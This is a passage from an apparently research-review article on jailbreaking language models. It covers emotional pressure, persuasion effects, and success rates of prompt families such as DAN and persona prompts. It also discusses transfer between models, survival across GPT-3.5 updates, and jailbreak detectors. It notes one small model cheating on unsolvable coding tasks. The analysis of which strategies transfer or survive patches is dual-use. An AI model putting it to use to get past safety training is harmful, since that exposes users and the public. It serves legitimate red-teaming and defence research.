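Urgency is the form of emotional pressure with the best evidence for an effect on refusals. Meincke and colleagues tested time limits as a form of scarcity and found that they raised GPT-4o mini's compliance by 72 points on the insult and 29 on the drug question. A disguised form of time pressure raised compliance by an average of only 9 points on the three newer models. Dolan reports that newer models may respond to an undisguised deadline by stating that such tactics won't work.

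Threats look weaker, and were among the less effective techniques on GPT-3.5. A small experiment on a different behaviour suggests why threatening prompts might sometimes seem to work. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small open model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four programming tasks that had no honest solution. He then sent follow-up messages in different emotional tones, 20 times each, and searched the answers for signs of cheating. These signs appeared in 11 of 20 runs when the message explicitly permitted a shortcut, 3 when it expressed urgency, 2 when it threatened to cancel the project, and none when it shamed the model.

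Real threats often come with an instruction or a permission, and in this experiment the permission had a much larger effect than the threat. The evidence that the threats themselves had an effect is weak, because a split as uneven as 3 runs to 0 would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time even if urgency had no effect. The threat message also mentioned that nobody was checking the hidden tests, so it wasn't purely a threat.

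Adding an emotional statement to a prompt can make a model refuse more harmless requests. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) put a first-person emotional statement before each of 512 harmful and harmless requests, leaving the requests themselves unchanged. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.2% to 21.4% on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and Qwen3-8B also shifted towards refusing them. Responses to harmful requests showed no consistent change, and Llama's rate of harmful compliance was zero with and without the emotional statement.

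This null result matters because a rate of zero could have risen substantially. But it covers only statements about the user's feelings, not demands on the model. Miao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kuznetsov and colleagues in which stressful text placed before harmful requests increased compliance, so the direction of the effect may depend on the kind of emotional text or on the model.

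The largest null result comes from a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user's opinion. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight current models 200 questions, then pushed a wrong answer or a one-sided opinion three times. The pushes had the same wording in every conversation, but in some conversations a fallacious argument or an expression of emotion came before them. The models gave in 15.0% of the time to plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotion. When the same models were compared on the same questions, emotion lowered the rate by 3.2 percentage points.

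Sometimes the drop was much larger. When a user who wanted approval for a personal choice turned from joy to despair, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of endorsing the choice fell from 85% to 30%. With a user who was in despair throughout, the rate was 72% at the same point in the conversation.

Giving in on a factual question is different from answering a forbidden one, so these figures can't be applied to jailbreaks. But the design includes a control that most evidence on emotional jailbreaks lacks, a condition in which the user simply repeats the request. A user who pleads after a refusal is also asking again, so without this control any success could be due to the repetition.

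Guilt and pleading have the least evidence. Among these tests, Usman's shaming message comes closest to guilt, and the statements Miao and colleagues added come closest to pleading. Neither experiment includes a user begging for an answer to a forbidden question.

### Why persuasion might work

The psychological interpretation is that models respond to social cues much as people do. Meincke and colleagues call this "parahuman" behaviour and suggest that it comes from training. Human writing contains many passages in which someone cites an expert or asks a relative for help and the other person agrees. Later training then rewards answers that people find cooperative. The model could reproduce this pattern without having the motives behind it.

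There are at least two other explanations. A persuasive prompt may make the request look legitimate, so that the model treats it as a different and safer case. Or the added text may make the harmful part a smaller share of the prompt, so that the prompt looks less like the requests the model learned to refuse. Testing each explanation would require different controls.

| Explanation | Useful control | Who has used it |
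|---|---|---|
| Learned human patterns | The same cue from a source that people would be less likely to follow | Meincke and Shapiro, in a comparison described to Dolan |
| Apparent legitimacy | A plain, legitimate reason without any persuasion | None of these experiments directly |
| Dilution | Neutral text of the same length | Meincke and colleagues in both studies, except for commitment |

Dilution can't explain most of the effects that Meincke and colleagues found, because their controls were about as long as their treatments. One neutral text raised compliance with the lidocaine question from 0.7% to 99.9%, but others left it at 1.0% or 4.7%, so the content of the text mattered as well as the amount. Adding text to Miao and colleagues' harmless requests also increased refusals. Dilution could still explain Zeng and colleagues' results, because they compared long persuasive prompts with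 short plain requests.

Legitimacy is harder to rule out as an explanation. An expert who asks about a drug is more likely than a stranger to have a good reason, and a question that many students ask sounds like coursework. These prompts use authority and social proof, but they also change what a sensible reader would infer about the request. Praise and favours give little evidence of the user's purpose, and they had the smallest effects in the 2026 study, at about 7 points each. That fits the legitimacy explanation, but the study used only one pair of prompts per principle, so it could easily be a coincidence.

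A fairer test would separate social influence from relevant information. For example, researchers could compare an endorsement from a famous chemist with one from an equally famous musician, and add a condition that gives a professional reason without naming anyone. If the musician's endorsement worked as well as the chemist's, legitimacy would be a poor explanation for the effect. If the professional reason alone worked as well as either endorsement, the effect could be explained without authority.

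The best evidence for learned human patterns is a comparison that Meincke and Shapiro described to Dolan. A model became more likely to follow an instruction when the prompt cited a survey of people in favour of it, but not when it cited a survey of AIs. The two prompts would be about the same length, which counts against dilution as the explanation. But they gave no figures, and a survey of people might also be better evidence than a survey of AIs that a request is acceptable. In their 2025 study, a claim about how often other language models had complied raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with the insult request by 5 points.

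Both the psychological explanation and the legitimacy explanation predict the drop in compliance when a model detects a tactic. People also resist persuasion they notice, and an obvious attempt at manipulation makes a request look suspicious. The two explanations may overlap, since a model could learn from human writing which cues usually accompany a legitimate request.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that whether a model gives in may depend more on the question than on the persuasion. On difficult logic puzzles, models adopted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve and in 3.5% of those about puzzles they could. If refusals work similarly, persuasion should have its largest effects on requests that training hasn't clearly taught the model to answer or refuse. The 2026 experiment tested only requests of that kind, so it can't show whether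 persuasion fails on clearer cases.

### How the techniques compare with users' prompts

The experiments mostly test strategies that users don't rely on. Pretending dominates the collected prompts, but the 2026 experiment uses it in both the treatment and the control, so it doesn't test pretending itself. Experimental treatments also typically change only a sentence or two, whereas users' prompts are often long and combine several strategies.

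Some persuasion techniques have counterparts in jailbreak prompts. Commitment resembles the gradual approach that some students used in the Sapienza challenge. *WildTeaming at Scale* lists a tactic of adding positive moral reasons to offset the harm in a request, which is close to a logical appeal. It also lists irrelevant details that hide the request, which are a pure example of dilution, along with fixed output formats and direct orders to comply. These three tactics don't obviously match any technique from the social psychology of persuasion.

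The Sapienza taxonomy overlaps more with the experiments, partly because Giarrusso and colleagues, who created it, had read the same work. They cite Zeng and colleagues' 40 techniques when introducing their persuasion family. They labelled 18% of conversations as persuasion, which is therefore evidence that students used such techniques, but not that the categories emerged independently from the students' prompts.

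Threats have the widest gap between how often users include them and how much evidence shows they work. They appear in two of the main text families of 2023, but the experiments tested them outside role-play and found little effect. A threat could still matter within a role by giving the character a reason to answer, or it could have no effect and remain only because users copied the whole prompt. Researchers could test this by comparing responses to the same persona prompt with the threat, with a neutral sentence in its place, and with an explicit instruction in its place.

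## Whether the categories predict success and transfer between models

The controlled experiments mostly tested techniques that researchers chose. To measure how well users' own strategies work, researchers have to run the prompts users wrote and compare the results by category. Liu and colleagues did this with their 78 prompts. Simulated jailbreaking was the most effective of their ten patterns, with a success rate of 93.5%, and program execution was the least effective, at 69.0%.

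Each of these two figures comes from only two prompts, since each prompt was tried 25 times per topic and 50 attempts are listed for each pattern. The 87.4% for character role play comes from 70 prompts.

The published rates also make the patterns look more alike than they were. Every attempt succeeded on two of the eight topics, political campaigning and government decision-making, so every pattern's rate includes the same perfect scores. The table below gives the rates with and without those topics.

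| Pattern | Prompts | Success rate, eight topics | Success rate, six topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jailbreaking | 2 | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Superior model | 10 | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Research experiment | 2 | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Translation | 1 | 89.5% | 86.0% |
| Assumed responsibility | 62 | 88.0% | 84.1% |
| Character role play | 70 | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Sudo mode | 2 | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Text continuation | 3 | 79.8% | 73.1% |
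| Logical reasoning | 2 | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| Program execution | 2 | 69.0% | 58.7% |

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but don't say which model these rates describe. The number of attempts fits a single model. It can't be GPT-4, because role-play prompts alone succeeded 1,393 times on harmful content, while GPT-4 gave only 882 forbidden answers on that topic to all 78 prompts. The rates presumably describe GPT-3.5, although on some topics they don't match the totals the paper gives for that model elsewhere.

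### One prompt with three labels

The three lowest patterns may rank so low because of a single prompt. For each question, Liu and colleagues list a pattern's average number of successes in five attempts and a measure of spread, which must be a standard deviation across the prompts in the pattern. Translation, which has only one prompt, always has a spread of zero, even on questions where that prompt succeeded in three attempts out of five. The spread therefore doesn't measure consistency between attempts, although Liu and colleagues treat a small spread as a sign of it.

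For a pattern with two prompts, the average plus the standard deviation gives the number of successes for the better prompt, and the average minus the standard deviation gives the number for the worse one. On one question about illegal activity, the program execution pattern has an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so one prompt succeeded in all five attempts and the other in none.

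The weaker program execution prompt succeeded in 37 of 150 attempts over the thirty questions on the six remaining topics. A logical reasoning prompt had exactly the same number of successes on each question, and the figures for text continuation also fit a prompt with those results. This is almost certainly one prompt with all three labels.

Without that prompt, program execution would rise from 58.7% to 92.7%, logical reasoning from 62.3% to 100%, and text continuation from 73.1% to 97.3%. All three would rank above simulated jailbreaking. Liu and colleagues attribute the low rate for program execution to ChatGPT sometimes describing the program instead of answering the question inside it. That probably explains this prompt's failures, but the other program execution prompt rarely failed.

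The averages for larger patterns depend less on any one prompt, but success rates still vary a lot between prompts within a pattern. On the first question about illegal activity, character role-play prompts succeeded 88% of the time, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. With five attempts per prompt, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points, so most of the variation comes from real differences between prompts. By comparison, superior model prompts averaged only 8 points higher than role-play prompts over the six topics.

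### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

The paper's tables give overall success rates of 87.2% for GPT-3.5 (13,603 of 15,600 attempts) and 74.6% for GPT-4 (11,638), although its text attributes the 87.2% to GPT-4. Without the two topics that neither model refused, the rates fall to 82.9% for GPT-3.5 and 66.1% for GPT-4.

When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions on the six remaining topics without a jailbreak prompt, it answered in 8 of 150 attempts (5.3%). The collected prompts therefore raised the rate by about 61 percentage points. At least some of these prompts were older than the model. DAN 9.0, for example, dates from 6 March 2023, eight days before OpenAI released GPT-4.

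This is a high rate of transfer, though between two models from the same developer. It doesn't show whether some strategies transfer better than others, because the paper breaks down only one model's results by pattern. Even with a breakdown for both models, a comparison of the three broad types would have been weak, since all but two of the prompts used pretending. Topic clearly mattered on GPT-4, where prompts succeeded in 76.5% of attempts on fraud and 45.2% of attempts on harmful content.

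### Eleven text families on six models

Shen and colleagues tested transfer more widely, on six models from five developers. They combined five prompts from each of their 11 main text families with 390 questions and ran each combination five times, which gave 107,250 responses per model. They counted a response as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of the subject did not count.

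| Model | All topics: baseline → average of 55 prompts | Illegal activity: baseline → average of 55 prompts | Best prompt, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% → 68.5% | 5.3% → 51.7% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% → 68.5% | 1.3% → 54.4% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% → 55.5% | 12.7% → 49.3% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% → 68.1% | 11.3% → 46.8% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% → 65.6% | 6.7% → 52.6% | 95.0% |
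| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% → 87.0% | 77.3% → 77.2% | 93.9% |

Averaged over all topics, the prompts raised the rate at which GPT-3.5 answered by 27.5 percentage points, but raised PaLM 2's by only 2.7. PaLM 2's average gain was small partly because it already answered most of the questions on several topics without the prompts, and there the prompts often made it answer less. On legal opinions, for example, its rate fell from 91.3% to 66.2%. On illegal activity, which PaLM 2 usually refused, the prompts raised the rate by 37 points, to nearly the same level as on GPT-3.5.

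Dolly has the highest baseline and average success rates in the table, but Databricks hadn't trained it with human feedback, and it refused few questions with or without a jailbreak prompt. Its answers are therefore little evidence that a prompt can overcome a refusal. Any measure of transfer has to use questions that the target model normally refuses.

The averages also hide large differences between prompts. On GPT-3.5, 37 of the 55 prompts had success rates above 80%, and 15 of those were above 95%. The overall average was only 68.5%, so the other 18 prompts can't have averaged more than about 32%. On average, then, a third of the prompts failed most of the time, even though they all came from the main families of 2023 and users had mostly written them for GPT-3.5.

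Five of the strongest prompts transferred between models, with success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No group had the best prompt on every model. The best prompt on GPT-4, Vicuna and Dolly came from the Toxic group, whose prompts demand profanity. The best on PaLM 2 came from the Advanced group, whose prompts combine a claimed developer mode with several other strategies. On GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM, the best prompt came from neither group.

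In both the Advanced and the Toxic group, the best prompt on each model succeeded at least 86% of the time. The best prompt may have differed between models, and its success rate is little evidence of how well the other four prompts worked. Shen and colleagues also report that the order of the families changed from topic to topic. Since the families group prompts by similar text and not by strategy, even a stable order would be only indirect evidence about pretending or privilege escalation.

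### When averages differ but don't predict

Knowing a prompt's category could still help to predict whether the prompt will work. How much it helps depends on how the differences between categories compare with the differences within them. Suppose that researchers test four prompts from each of three categories and get these invented results:

| Category | Success rates of its four prompts | Average |
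|---|---|---|
| Pretending | 90%, 80%, 20%, 10% | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | 90%, 90%, 30%, 30% | 60% |
| Attention shifting | 80%, 60%, 20%, 0% | 40% |

A summary of this experiment would probably report that privilege escalation is the most effective strategy and that it beats attention shifting by 20 points. But every category contains prompts that usually work and prompts that usually fail. A common way to measure what the category contributes is the share of variance it explains:

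share explained = variation between category averages / total variation

Total variation is the sum of the squared differences between each prompt's success rate and the overall average, which is 50% here. With rates written as fractions, it is 1.34. The variation between categories is the same sum with each prompt's rate replaced by its category average. The pretending category contributes nothing because its average equals the overall average, and the other two categories contribute 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 each. The categories explain 0.08 / 1.34, or about 6%, of the total variation.

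Even 6% overstates how much the categories explain. Any labels will explain some variance in a small sample, because the averages of small groups differ by chance. If the three labels were shuffled at random among the twelve prompts, they would explain 18% of the variance on average.

A stricter test is to predict each prompt's success from the results of the others. Without the labels, the best guess for a prompt is the average of the other eleven. With the labels, it is the average of the other three in its category. In this example, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 36 points without the labels and 43 points with them. The labels make the predictions worse because each category average rests on only three prompts.

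With thousands of prompts and the same pattern of results, the 20-point gap between privilege escalation and attention shifting would be highly significant, but the categories would still explain only about 6% of the variance.

### Five categories on three models

Yu and colleagues provide the best real data for this comparison, because their 448 prompts are less dominated by a single category. They tested the prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, using questions sampled from a set of 161 on six topics, and collected five answers for each combination of prompt and question. Two annotators scored every answer on the user study's scale of 0 to 3, and a third settled disagreements.

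The success rates below count any answer that wasn't a refusal, even one with no useful information. The standard deviations are apparently for individual combinations of prompt, question and model.

| Category | Prompts | Average length in words | Success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised intent | 10 | 40 | 21% | 37 points |
| Structured response | 42 | 117 | 20% | 36 points |
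| Role play | 141 | 253 | 24% | 39 points |
| Hybrid strategies | 37 | 318 | 29% | 42 points |
| Virtual AI simulation | 218 | 359 | 27% | 41 points |

Yu and colleagues conclude that virtual AI simulation and hybrid strategies are the most effective. These strategies do have the highest averages, but the best and worst categories differ by 9 points, and the standard deviations are about four times that difference. If every prompt had the same number of questions, the category would explain about 0.4% of the variance in these results.

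That figure can't be compared directly with the 6% in the invented example. Much of the variation here comes from differences between questions and models, and from chance, since each combination had only five answers. The categories would explain a larger share of the differences between prompts' averages, but the standard deviations don't show how much larger.

Stricter scoring doesn't change the order much. The researchers also took the highest score among the five answers for each combination. Averaged over questions, these scores ranged from 0.70 for structured response to 0.95 for hybrids, out of a maximum of 3.

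The topic of the question made a bigger difference than the category of the prompt. Role-play prompts, for example, succeeded 12% of the time on explicit content and 35% on misinformation. All five categories did worst on explicit content and best on misinformation. The order of the categories was fairly similar across topics. Hybrids succeeded most often on five of the six topics, and virtual AI simulation did on malware. This consistency suggests that the small differences between categories are real, but it is weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be because the same prompts were used for every topic.

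Prompt length could account for some of those differences. The two categories with the shortest prompts have the lowest success rates, and the two with the longest have the highest. On GPT-3.5, Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between a prompt's length and its success rate, which is highly statistically significant but explains only about 4% of the variance.

The correlation is weaker in Shen and colleagues' 55 prompts (0.16), but a sample that small is compatible with anything from a slight negative correlation to one of about 0.4, so the two results don't conflict. Neither study shows that length itself matters, because longer prompts can also contain more strategies.

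### Prompts that worked on every model

Yu and colleagues call a jailbreak prompt universal if, over all topics and all three models, it has an average success rate above 50% and an average highest score above 1. Only four of the 448 prompts qualified. One was role play, one was virtual AI simulation and two were hybrids.

Two of the four universal prompts are hybrids, compared with 8% of the collection. If the four had been drawn at random, at least two would have been hybrids about 4% of the time. This is suggestive, but it rests on two prompts, and the researchers had no reason to predict it in advance. Hybrids were also the most effective category on GPT-4, which resisted the prompts better than the other two models did.

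If combining strategies helps, the hybrid label doesn't show why. A hybrid prompt might succeed because it contains an especially effective strategy, because two strategies work better together, or because one of them works on a model where the other fails.

For most prompts, the category is a poor predictor of transfer. Role play and virtual AI simulation contain 359 prompts between them, and only two were universal, meaning that they met the standard on all three models. Predicting that a prompt in either category was not universal would therefore almost always be right.

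Yu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the strongest of these four prompts. Replacing the name of the model's character had little effect on the success rate, but removing the repeated description of that character as immoral lowered it about as much as removing the instructions never to refuse. These features are more specific than the category, and a coder would put all of the versions in the same one because the model still plays a character in each.

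### Predicting transfer without any labels

Other, non-psychological properties predict transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 20 open models with a standard set of 313 harmful requests. It used open models because one of its measures requires access to a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text.

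The paper identifies two factors that predict whether a jailbreak tested on one model (the source) will transfer to another (the target). The first is the jailbreak's strength on the source, defined as the average score a judge gives the source's answers. A prompt that gets a detailed answer every time is stronger than one that gets only an occasional vague answer.

The other factor is how similar the two models are. The researchers give both models the same harmless prompts and record the activations. For each prompt, they find the other prompts whose activations are closest to it (its nearest neighbours) in each model. The similarity is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common:

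similarity = average of (shared neighbours / neighbours compared)

Suppose one of the prompts is a question about baking bread, and the researchers look at its ten nearest neighbours in each of two models. If four prompts appear on both lists, the similarity for that question is 0.4. The researchers then average this score over all the prompts. Two models can have a high similarity even if their activations have different numbers of dimensions, because the measure only compares which prompts are close together. Few pairs of models in the study scored above 0.5.

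Jailbreaks transferred more often when they were stronger and when the two models were more similar. Transfer also increased when the researchers made one model more similar to another, which suggests that similarity helps cause transfer and isn't just a sign of something else, such as a shared developer.

Neither factor requires classifying a prompt as pretending or privilege escalation. The similarity of two models doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can't explain why one jailbreak transfers between them and another doesn't. Strength can explain some of that difference, but measuring it requires testing the prompt on at least one model first. A good set of categories would be useful because researchers could use it to predict transfer before any test.

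A jailbreak's apparent strength may also partly depend on the request. The same jailbreak will usually score higher on a borderline request than on one that models almost always refuse, and a request that is borderline for one model may be borderline for others. Unless a study compares jailbreaks on the same requests, some of a jailbreak's apparent transfer between models could be due to easier requests.

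The choice of judge also affects how much transfer is measured. Judges that counted non-refusals as successes made transfer look much more common than it was, so the researchers used StrongREJECT. Yu and colleagues' rates that count every non-refusal may have the same problem, although their standard for universal prompts also considered the level of detail.

### Personas and ciphers

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* provides the clearest evidence that a prompt's type can affect whether it transfers between models. Jailbreaks built around a persona transfer far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher. The researchers' explanation is that prompts in ordinary language exploit features that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

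A difference in ability could produce the same result. A model has to decode a cipher before it can give the forbidden answer, and some models can't do this reliably. A cipher that succeeds on a capable model may therefore fail on a smaller one, even if the smaller model's safety training is no better. The program execution prompt that lowered three of the patterns in Liu and colleagues' ranking seems to have failed for a similar reason.

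Differences in transfer between types of prompt might also come from differences in strength, as measured by scores on the source model. If persona prompts scored 0.9 and cipher prompts scored 0.6, persona prompts would probably transfer more often even if the type made no difference. Comparing persona and cipher prompts with equal scores would rule this out.

The paper describes this comparison as a qualitative analysis, so it doesn't settle how much the type of prompt adds to strength and similarity. It also compares an ordinary-language strategy, personas, with a technical one, ciphers. Nearly all the user-written prompts in the early collections are in ordinary language, and most use some form of pretending, so a rule that personas transfer better than ciphers would make the same prediction for almost all of them.

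The psychological categories make finer distinctions, such as whether a persona prompt also claims special privileges or threatens the model, but none of these studies measures whether those distinctions predict transfer. Structured response had the lowest success rate in Yu and colleagues' results, which fits the coarser distinction because the category includes requests for answers in unusual languages. But it also includes prompts that supply the opening words of the answer, which require no decoding.

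### What a direct test would need

To test the categories directly, researchers would have to compare two predictions for the same prompt on the same model. One would use information that is available without a codebook: the question, the target model, the prompt's length and, if another model has already been tested, the prompt's strength on that model and the similarity of the two models. The other would use all of this plus the category labels. The value of the labels would be the reduction in error:

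value of labels = 1 − (squared error with labels / squared error without labels)

A value of 0.2 would mean the labels removed a fifth of the remaining error. A negative value would mean they made the predictions worse, as they did in the invented example when each prompt was predicted from the others.

Researchers would have to test the predictions on prompts and models they hadn't used to calculate the averages. Because collections contain many versions of the same prompt, researchers should hold out all versions of a prompt together. To test transfer, they should also hold out each target model in turn, and then all models from each developer, since models from one developer may share training data and safety methods.

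Coders would need to label the prompts before seeing any results, because they might be more inclined to see a special strategy in a prompt that they knew had worked. The codebook would need to allow several labels per prompt. At least two coders should label each prompt separately and report their agreement for every category, because a label that two people apply differently can't predict much.

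The questions should be ones that every target model usually refuses, and each model's baseline should get as many attempts as the jailbreak prompts do. Researchers should also check the judge's errors separately for each category, since a judge might, for example, mistake in-character refusals for answers.

Such a test would need many more independent prompts than the existing studies have. Suppose that the success rates of text families within a category have a standard deviation of 35 points, a little more than in the invented example. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two categories of equal size at the usual 5% significance level, the number of families in each category must be about

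families per category = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Detecting a 25-point difference, about the size of the gap between Liu and colleagues' best and worst patterns, would require 31 families in each category. Detecting a 10-point difference, slightly more than Yu and colleagues found between their best and worst categories, would require 192 per category. The 1,405 jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected over a year included only 131 families in total.

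Researchers could reduce that number by pairing each user's prompt with an otherwise identical version that adds or removes a given strategy, which would remove most of the differences between families. They would still need many families, because a strategy that helps one persona prompt may do nothing for another. They would also have to test every pair on several models to learn whether the effect transfers.

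## Which prompts survive model updates

An updated model is another target to which a jailbreak prompt may or may not transfer. It differs from a rival company's model because the developer may have studied the prompts that worked on the previous version. What survives an update could be a text, a family or a strategy:

- A text survives if the same wording still works on the newer model.
- A text family survives if some edited versions of the text still work.
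- A strategy survives if prompts that use it still work, including new prompts that share no wording with the old ones.

A jailbreak strategy can still work after every existing prompt that uses it has stopped working. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse 100 known persona prompts, and all of them stop working. Users then write 20 new persona prompts, and 15 succeed. Researchers who retested only the old prompts would wrongly conclude that pretending no longer works as a strategy.

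An update can also change how often the model answers plain questions, so each version needs its own baseline. A prompt's gain is its success rate minus that baseline.

### The same prompts on three snapshots

Shen and colleagues tested the same prompts on three 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5. They used 129 prompts from the smaller families and the 55 prompts from the main text families that they had also tested on six models.

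| Snapshot | Baseline | Main families: average | Main families: best prompt | Smaller families: average | Smaller families: best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100.0% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100.0% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June update reduced the average gain for the main families only slightly, from 27.5 percentage points to 25.8. In November it fell to −31.3, so the model answered questions much less often with these prompts than without them. Of the 55 prompts, 39 succeeded in fewer than 10% of attempts.

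The November model answered roughly 42% of the questions without jailbreak prompts and a much smaller share with them, so the prompts were causing it to refuse questions it would otherwise have answered.

The true success rate in November may have been even lower than 10.3%. ChatGLM, an open model, judged the answers using instructions that included 15 labelled examples. Its labels matched the researchers' on 89.8% of 400 answers. Its published precision and recall imply that it counted about 14% of the failures in that sample as successes. Plain refusals are probably easier to judge than the answers in the sample, but an error rate even close to 14% could account for most of the November successes.

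Three of the 129 prompts from the smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time with their original wording, compared with 50 in March. Two came from Discord and one from FlowGPT. The smaller families did slightly worse than the main ones in March and June but slightly better in November. This would make sense if OpenAI had concentrated on widely shared prompts, although three prompts are too few to show why they still worked.

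### What the November model recognised

Shen and colleagues also put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, into the prompts that had stopped working. The November model still refused to answer, so the refusal must have depended on the text around the question. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts, but they could not tell whether it was part of the model's training or a separate filter.

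Their tests of separate filters also suggest that the safeguard didn't work by looking for harmful content. Three filters that do look for it, including OpenAI's moderation tool, lowered the average success rate on the March snapshot by only 2 to 9 percentage points. The November update lowered it by 57 points from the June level.

The model's refusals to do the sums don't show which feature of the text triggered them. The trigger may have been wording from known prompts, or the model may have learned to refuse any request to play a character without rules. Rewording the prompts restored part of their success, which suggests that the model was responding to the wording rather than the strategy.

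However, OpenAI can't have relied only on exact copies of the prompts. An average of only two accounts shared each of the smaller families, yet the success rate of prompts in those families fell by 45 percentage points between June and November. The test also included the latest prompt from each main family. In five of the 11 families, that prompt apparently dates from after 6 November, so OpenAI is unlikely to have had it when preparing the snapshot. Even so, none of the 55 prompts tested succeeded half the time.

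These results are consistent with a safeguard that responds to phrasing shared by many jailbreak prompts. Such a safeguard could block whole families of edited prompts but miss a new prompt that uses the same strategy in different words.

Harmless role-play prompts would be a useful control. The researchers' collection contains many ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character, and a test could add the same arithmetic problem to these and to the jailbreak prompts. If the model answered the problem in the ordinary prompts but refused it in the jailbreak prompts, it would not be reacting to role-play in general. New prompts with rule-breaking characters could then show whether it was reacting to that narrower strategy or only to familiar phrasing.

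### Prompts that people kept sharing

How long people share a prompt is a poor measure of how long it works. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Basic family, which contains the original DAN prompt, may have stopped spreading after October 2023 because developers kept patching their models. But the family's last recorded prompt dates from 11 October, almost four weeks before the November model snapshot, and the prompts they tested were still almost as effective on the June snapshot as before.

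Patching is still a possible explanation, because the ChatGPT website may not have run exactly the same versions as the dated snapshots. Users may also have moved on to newer prompts for other reasons. The Virtualization family disappeared from the data in early May, before the June snapshot existed.

Users were still posting prompts from other families (Advanced, Fictional, Toxic, Exception and Narrative) after the 6 November update. They may have been using these prompts on older snapshots or on other companies' models, and some may have posted them without checking whether they still worked.

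The paper's most striking figure on persistence has the same problem. Of the five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the earliest had been online for over 240 days. But the researchers measured those success rates on model snapshots from March 2023, so the 240 days measure only how long the text had been available. The November results show that a prompt could remain online after it had stopped working on the newest version.

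### Successive versions of one persona prompt

Liu and colleagues compared four versions of DAN, with 200 attempts for each. Fifty of those 200 were on the two topics that neither model ever refused, so the table also gives the results without them.

| Version | Recorded date | Successes in 200 attempts | Successes in the other 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 25 February 2023 | 93 | 43 (28.7%) |
| 7.0 | 25 February 2023 | 196 | 146 (97.3%) |
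| 8.6 | 25 February 2023 | 197 | 147 (98.0%) |
| 9.0 | 6 March 2023 | 200 | 150 (100.0%) |

The researchers explain that OpenAI gradually noticed the older versions and began banning them, so users had to keep changing the prompt. That would mean individual versions stopped working while the family survived. But the researchers tested all four versions in the same study, and better writing could also explain the results, since users who saw version 5.0 fail could have improved it even if OpenAI had done nothing.

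Testing the prompts on an earlier model would help show whether OpenAI patched version 5.0 or users simply wrote a better prompt in version 9.0. If OpenAI patched version 5.0, that version should work well on a model from before the patch. If version 9.0 is simply a better prompt, it should do well on the earlier model and version 5.0 should do badly. The explanations could both be true, in which case version 5.0 should do better on the earlier model than on the later one, but still worse than version 9.0.

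The dates don't help much either. Three versions have the same date, which is probably when someone uploaded them to the website. Version 5.0 was far less successful than version 7.0, although OpenAI had equally long to notice both, according to the recorded dates.

Most of the apparent trend comes from that one difference. The rise from 196 successes to 200 could be due to chance, even if all the attempts were independent. The series therefore shows that one version was much weaker than three others at the time of the test, not that each patch led to a better prompt.

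### How detectors fall behind

A developer can also respond to new prompts by updating a separate detector, which is quicker than retraining the chatbot. Piet and colleagues studied how often such a detector needs updating. They fine-tuned a small language model on the first month of data, and nine months later it was missing 5.5% of jailbreaks. Over the whole test period, it missed 4.2% when set to flag one ordinary request in a thousand by mistake. Retraining it every week with human labels reduced the share it missed to 0.3%.

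The human labels turned out to be unnecessary. In another version of the experiment, the researchers retrained the detector each week on its own labels for the new prompts, and it also missed only 0.3%. This can work only if most new prompts resemble earlier ones closely enough for the old detector to label them correctly. Each retraining then adds slightly newer wording to the detector's training data, which helps it label the following week's prompts.

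The method became less reliable when the researchers started the detector with one week of labelled data instead of a month. With a limit of three false alarms per thousand ordinary requests, the detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when they retrained it weekly on its own labels. It missed 4.5% when they retrained it every two months, the same as with no retraining.

The detector also did badly on prompts that looked very unlike its training data. It caught only 14% of the successful prompts from one attack program and 10% from another. A separate method, which tested whether a suspected jailbreak also worked with other harmful questions, caught 79% and 51%. That method depends less on familiar wording because it is based on a prompt's effect on a model.

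The results show whether a detector can still recognise the prompts in circulation, not whether those prompts still work on updated chatbots. A detector can become less accurate because users have turned to unfamiliar prompts, even if all the old ones still work. Piet and colleagues suggest that prompts changed because developers trained their models against the existing ones, but didn't test old prompts on successive models.

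Their simulation of prompt use may also exaggerate how many new prompts appeared later, because it dates each prompt to the day its net votes peaked. A prompt that users posted in March but liked most in August counts as new in August. The gradual change in the data is therefore partly a change in which prompts were popular, rather than in what users were writing.

### Older prompts on newer models

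*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested 73 jailbreak prompts on six small open models released in 2024 and 2025. The team collected prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub, public datasets and research papers, and wrote some variants itself. An unnamed language model judged whether each answer complied at least partly, and people checked a sample of its judgements.

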